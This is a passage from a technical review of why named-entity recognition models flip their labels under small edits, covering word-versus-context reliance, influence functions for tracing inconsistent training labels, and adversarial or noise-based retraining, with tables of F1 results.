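One possible general cause is that labellers mostly recognise names they have learned, so their predictions for unfamiliar names are unreliable. *Interpretability Analysis* tests how well a labeller does with only the word or only its context. The word-only models receive each word without its sentence. The context-only recurrent network labels a word using the states on either side of it. To test BERT on context alone, the researchers replaced one word at a time with an unused vocabulary symbol.

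All the models in the table were trained on CoNLL-2003 news stories. The "right type" columns show how often a model gave a name word the right type once it had recognised the word as part of a name. These rates are calculated from two published recall figures.

| | F1, CoNLL | Right type, CoNLL | F1, Wikipedia | Right type, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with CRF, full input | 91.0 | 94% | 63.6 | 77% |
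| Word only (GloVe vectors) | 77.2 | 86% | 53.4 | 65% |
| Context only (recurrent network) | 59.8 | 90% | 30.2 | 79% |
| BERT, full input | 92.5 | 95% | 75.2 | 85% |
| BERT, word only | 80.3 | 84% | 58.0 | 66% |
| BERT, context only | 51.6 | 86% | 52.2 | 83% |

Even a lookup table that gives each word its most frequent training label reaches 67.7 on CoNLL, more than either context-only model. This is partly because 65% of the name words in the CoNLL test set also occur in the training data, compared with 42% in the Wikipedia text. The study concludes from these results that labellers rely mainly on the names themselves.

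The "right type" columns complicate this conclusion. The context-only models have low F1 scores largely because they are bad at telling whether the hidden word is a name. When they recognise a name word, they choose its type at least as well as the word-only models. On Wikipedia, context-only BERT gave 76.2% of all name words the right type, slightly more than full BERT (75.1%), but it also labelled many ordinary words as names. Memorised names may therefore explain missed entities better than they explain changes between location and organisation.

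These figures probably overstate what the surrounding sentence contributes. Hiding "Manchester" leaves "United" in place, so "context" includes the rest of a longer name. The symbol used to hide words also never appeared in BERT's training for the task.

Another model in the study shows how the balance between word and context shifts. It multiplies the word's vector and the context's vector by separate learned weights, called gates, and adds the results:

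$$x_i = g_w\,x_i^{\text{word}} + g_c\,x_i^{\text{context}}$$

For name words, the context gate averaged 0.906 whether the prediction was right or wrong. The word gate averaged 0.831 for right predictions and 0.651 for wrong ones. The researchers see this as a sign that the model depends too much on the word. Alternatively, the word gate may close on unfamiliar words, so that the context determines the prediction. If so, editing the context should change predictions for unfamiliar names more often than for familiar ones. A set of edited pairs and the training data are enough to test this.

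The researchers also tested whether the context contains enough information to label a word. They took 200 words that the context-only network had labelled wrongly, hid each one, and asked three people for its type. The majority answer was right for 23.5% of the words and wrong for 55.5%, and the other 21% had no majority. In "the granddaughter of ___'s Fascist dictator Benito Mussolini", where the missing word is "Italy", all three people chose "person". Of 20 words that the network had labelled correctly, the majority got 17 right.

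When people saw only the word, they were right in 132 of the same 200 cases. This comparison is biased in favour of the word, because the researchers had picked cases where the context had led the network to a wrong prediction.

Context-only BERT was right on 53% of the 200, including about half of those where people had failed. The researchers suspect it had learned similar contexts from the training data. CoNLL has many such contexts, for example "France 0 Italy 1", where both countries are labelled as organisations because they are teams. A labeller that depends on patterns people don't notice could easily change its prediction after an edit that people consider harmless.

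An oracle that picks the right answer whenever either context-only model gives it would reach an F1 of 83.7 on CoNLL, compared with 59.8 for the better of the two models. The models evidently use different clues, although an oracle also benefits from lucky guesses. As a repair, the study proposes reducing the influence of the current word in some randomly chosen training examples so that the labeller has to use the context more, but it does not test this.

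### Training examples

A labeller may also change its prediction because its training labels are inconsistent. In CoNLL, the city in a football club's name is sometimes labelled as a location and sometimes as an organisation. Jain and Wallace developed "segment influence" to trace a prediction back to such labels.

Their exact definition involves retraining. One removes the labels of a training segment, such as "Manchester United" in one sentence, but keeps the words. The training loss then allows every possible labelling of that segment. After retraining, one measures how much the loss has changed on a segment of a test sentence. The loss of a segment from word *c* to word *d* is

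$$L_{[c,d]} = -\log p\bigl(y_{[c,d]} \mid \text{all other labels},\, X\bigr)$$

Retraining for every segment would take far too long, so they approximate the effect of giving a training segment slightly more weight:

$$I = -\,\nabla L_{\text{test}}^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla L_{\text{train}}$$

The gradients are with respect to the model's weights, and *H* contains the second derivatives of the total training loss. If *I* is negative, the training segment supports the test label, because giving that segment more weight in training lowers the test loss. If *I* is positive, the segment opposes the label.

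For large models they simplify further by leaving out *H*, using only the weights of the output layer, and treating each training word as its own segment. Apart from a term for the CRF's transitions, the influence of one word on another is then

$$I = -\,(e_{\text{test}}\cdot e_{\text{train}})\,(h_{\text{test}}\cdot h_{\text{train}})$$

Here *h* is a word's last-layer vector. The error *e* has one entry per label, equal to 1 minus the model's probability for the reference label and 0 minus its probability for each other label. Suppose the reference label of a test word is location, but the model gives location 0.3 and organisation 0.7, so the error is (0.7, −0.7). A similar training word is labelled organisation, and the model gives that label 0.8, so the error is (−0.2, 0.2). The dot product of the errors is −0.28. If the dot product of the vectors is 5, *I* is +1.4, so the training word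 opposes the label location. If the model gives a training word's reference label a probability of 1, that word has an error of zero and no influence, however similar it is to the test word.

Jain and Wallace traced errors, not flips, but the same simplifications give a formula for flips. More weight on a training word changes the gap between the edited and original sentences' margins in proportion to

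$$(e_{\text{train},\mathrm{LOC}} - e_{\text{train},\mathrm{ORG}})\; h_{\text{train}}\cdot(h_{\text{edited}} - h_{\text{original}})$$

The training words to inspect are therefore those whose vectors point in the direction in which the edit moved the labelled word.

To check the approximation, Jain and Wallace removed 400 influential training words, one at a time, and retrained a small linear model each time. The predicted and actual changes in loss correlated at 0.89. This supports the version with *H* on a linear model, but provides little evidence about the simplified version on a deep network.

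They tested the simplified version on predictions with a known cause. They inserted an artificial marker into 10% of the training sentences, and the labeller learned to label the word after it as a person. For every test word that followed a marker, the simplified version ranked a training word next to a marker as the most influential. Ordinary influence functions, which score whole training examples, ranked an example with the marker first only 26.3% of the time.

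Another test used the football problem. Starting from a corrected version of CoNLL, they changed the labels of city names in 20 football reports from organisation to location, and gave random labels to the entities in 100 other documents. Influence methods found the football errors much faster than simple methods such as looking for training words with a high loss, but were slightly worse at finding the random errors. Whole-example influence did almost as well as segment influence in this test.

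Segment influence had a clearer advantage on medical abstracts, where only some annotators had included doses in treatment names. For each dose that the model wrongly labelled as part of a treatment, Jain and Wallace checked whether doses had opposite labels in the strongest supporting and opposing training examples. This was true in 97.9% of cases with segment influence and 35.4% with whole-example influence. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 48 words. A simple search for similar training words with conflicting labels reached 87.5%, but the user has to suspect the inconsistency before searching for it.

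None of these tests corrected the labels and retrained the model to see whether its errors disappeared. To test this for flips, one could correct the labels that segment influence identifies in one copy of the training data, correct the same number of randomly chosen sports labels in another, and retrain the model on each. If the inconsistent labels cause the model to flip between labelling "Victoria" as the state and as the team, the first correction should remove more of these flips than the second.

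### The kind of edit

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, looked for the cause in the edit rather than in the name or the training labels. They hypothesised that an edit does more harm if the model can easily learn to detect it, and tested this on classifiers of whole texts, not on sequence labellers.

To measure this "learnability", they gave each text a random label, 0 or 1, and then altered some of the texts labelled 1, for example by adding typos. Since the labels are random, the typos are the only useful clue. After training a model on these texts, they calculated

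$$\text{learnability} = \text{accuracy on altered texts} - \text{accuracy on the same texts unaltered}$$

using test texts with the label 1. They repeated this with between 0.1% and 100% of the eligible training texts altered, and combined the results into an average. A model that detects the edit after a few examples gets a high average.

They found that more learnable edits tended to reduce accuracy more in models trained normally on film reviews, restaurant and business reviews, and pairs of questions. Across four models and eight kinds of edit, the rank correlation between learnability and the change in accuracy was −0.64, −0.82 and −0.70 on the three datasets. Adding altered texts to the training data also helped more against the more learnable edits, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85.

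Zhang, Pan and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between learnability and robustness. A simple alternative explanation is that severe edits are both easy to detect and harmful. On film reviews, the most learnable edit replaced letters with digits, as in "qui3t", and this also destroys the words the classifier depends on.

The hypothesis fits the Hyderabad case poorly. All eight edits visibly damage the text, for example with typos, stray capitals or shuffled words. Zhang, Pan and colleagues excluded edits such as swapping "he" and "she", because nobody could tell an altered text from an ordinary one. "Four hours" is as ordinary as "four minutes", so this edit should have low learnability and do little harm, yet the label changes. Learnability might still help to explain flips caused by misspellings or odd punctuation. One could test this by measuring the learnability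 of each kind of edit on a labeller and comparing it with the flip rates.

### Training on edits chosen by attribution

If a diagnosis is right, a repair based on it should work. The method of Jin and colleagues comes closest to testing this on labellers. It ranks the words of a sentence with integrated gradients and replaces the top one, two or three. As in *RockNER*, the new names come from Wikidata and the new context words from a language model. The method then adds the altered sentences closest in meaning to the original to the training data.

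Their attributions seem to conflict with the finding that labellers rely mainly on names. On CoNLL, integrated gradients selected context words 98.9% of the time, although context makes up only 83.2% of all words. To get a better balance, Jin and colleagues used "disentanglement", which means training a separate network to replace the name words' vectors with ones that contain no information about the context. The share of context words then fell to 81.3%, about what random choice would give. But these attributions describe the labeller's response to altered vectors, not to the ones it normally uses.

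The paper's abstract states that training on the altered sentences improved F1 by 8% on CoNLL-2003 and 18% on OntoNotes "over originally trained NER model". According to the results section, these are gains in F1 under attack, measured on sentences that the program had altered to fool the labeller. They can't be gains on the ordinary test sets, because the original models already scored 98% and 90.3% there. The paper gives no F1 on ordinary text after this training, so it doesn't show whether the repair made the model worse on unedited sentences.

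Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Large Language NER models using Disentanglement and Word Attributions*, extended the work to larger models. The 8% and 18% in the abstract are the same BERT results, although the abstract presents them as results for a large language model. F1 under attack rose after training by 3.1% for Llama 2, with seven billion parameters, and by about 4% for T5. The team computed the T5 attributions on a modified copy with a new classification layer in place of the part that generates the answer, so they may not describe how the original T5 chooses its labels.

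The later paper also compares ways of choosing which words to replace. A lower F1 means a more damaging attack on the BERT labeller.

| How the program chose the words | F1 under attack, CoNLL | F1 under attack, OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 87% | 61% |
| Words frequent in this text but rare elsewhere (TF-IDF) | 90% | 58% |
| KernelSHAP | 86% | 61% |
| Integrated gradients, ordinary vectors | 86% | 69% |
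| Integrated gradients, disentangled vectors | 82% | 51% |

The full method clearly beats random choice, but the two standard attribution methods do not. Integrated gradients on the labeller's ordinary vectors did about as well as random choice on CoNLL and worse on OntoNotes. The fourth row comes from a separate experiment, but the settings were probably the same, because the full method has the same scores in both. The attribution methods' weak results fit the earlier point that replacing a word with a large attribution does not necessarily flip the label.

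### Repairs that used no explanation

Srinivasan and Vajjala improved their labellers without knowing why the models failed. They trained on 60% of the test sentences with shuffled names and refilled context, and tested on the remaining 40%. They tried both continuing to train the existing model on the edited sentences alone (fine-tuning) and training a new model on the original training data plus the edited sentences (retraining). The table gives the average F1 over ten runs.

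| | English, edited | English, original | German, edited | German, original | Hindi, edited | Hindi, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Retraining | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Retraining was significantly better than fine-tuning for German and Hindi, but fine-tuning has the practical advantage that it doesn't need the original training data.

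Part of the gain may not come from greater robustness. The edited sentences come from the test set, so the new models had trained on near copies of many original test sentences. This could have contributed to the higher scores on the original German and Hindi text. The shuffled names also come from the test set, so names in the 40% used for testing may also occur in the 60% used for training. A labeller that memorises names would benefit from any overlap without becoming more robust. Training another copy with the same number of unedited test sentences added would show how much the edits themselves contributed.

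Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2020), in *NAT*, trained labellers to cope with misspellings and errors from scanned text. They randomly inserted, deleted and replaced characters in the training sentences, and tried two training objectives. The first, data augmentation, adds the ordinary loss on the noisy sentence *x̃* to the loss on the clean sentence *x*:

$$L_0(x, y) + \alpha\,L_0(\tilde x, y)$$

The second, the stability objective, penalises differences between the predictions for the two sentences:

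$$L_0(x, y) + \alpha \sum_i \sum_j p(y_i = j \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y_i = j \mid x)}{p(y_i = j \mid \tilde x)}$$

The weight α controls how much the noisy sentence counts. These are the F1 scores on English CoNLL-2003, with errors modelled on real scanning software and a published collection of misspellings:

| | Ordinary text | Scanning errors | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flair, ordinary training | 92.1 | 76.4 | 75.1 |
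| Flair, data augmentation | 92.6 | 84.8 | 83.6 |
| Flair, stability objective | 92.0 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| BERT, ordinary training | 90.9 | 68.2 | 65.7 |
| BERT, data augmentation | 90.8 | 79.3 | 75.4 |
| BERT, stability objective | 91.0 | 78.2 | 73.5 |

The stability objective penalises changes in probability whether or not the label changes, so it addresses flips only indirectly. If the probability of location falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and organisation takes the rest, the label flips and the penalty is 0.08. If it falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the label stays the same but the penalty is 0.18. The penalty also does not include the CRF's transition scores, so it would be zero for the second token in the earlier two-token example, even though that token's label flips.

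Namysl and colleagues also trained models on noise that followed the scanning software's error pattern. These models were at most slightly better than those trained on noise with all characters equally likely. A repair can therefore work nearly as well when its designers don't know which errors to expect, so its success is poor evidence that they had found the cause.

### The comparison a diagnosis needs

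Any extra training on edited sentences may make a labeller steadier, so a gain supports a diagnosis only if edits chosen using the explanation help more than the same number of random edits. Suppose a labeller has 200 flips on a set of new edited pairs, and training on 1,000 edits chosen using the explanation reduces this to 120. The explanation has contributed a lot if training on 1,000 random edits instead leaves 170 flips, but almost nothing if it leaves 125.

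None of these studies made this comparison. Jin and colleagues compared attribution with random choice for attacks, but not for training. The earlier of their two papers does compare their training with training on BERT-Attack's edits, which raised F1 under attack by 5% instead of 8%. But BERT-Attack also searches for damaging edits, so this doesn't show how well random edits would work, and the paper doesn't specify whether both models faced the same attack. Neither Srinivasan and Vajjala nor Namysl and colleagues used explanations to choose their edits.

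The comparison needs several training runs per group, because retraining alone changes many labels. The test pairs must also be new. Pairs selected because the original model gets them wrong would make almost any retrained copy look better, since it would get some of them right by chance. The results should include F1 on ordinary text, because a labeller that labels every name a location would never flip between location and organisation.

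Training on edits chosen using the explanation could clearly beat training on random edits just because the chosen sentences have small margins. Such sentences may be useful training material whatever causes the predictions to flip. A third group of 1,000 edits, chosen only for their small margins, would test this.

A specific diagnosis should also predict which flips the repair won't fix. If the labeller confuses clubs with places because of sports words, training on edits to those words should reduce flips in match reports much more than flips caused by misspelled names in business news. If both fall by the same amount, the extra training has probably made the labeller steadier in general, and the sports words may have contributed little to the original flips.
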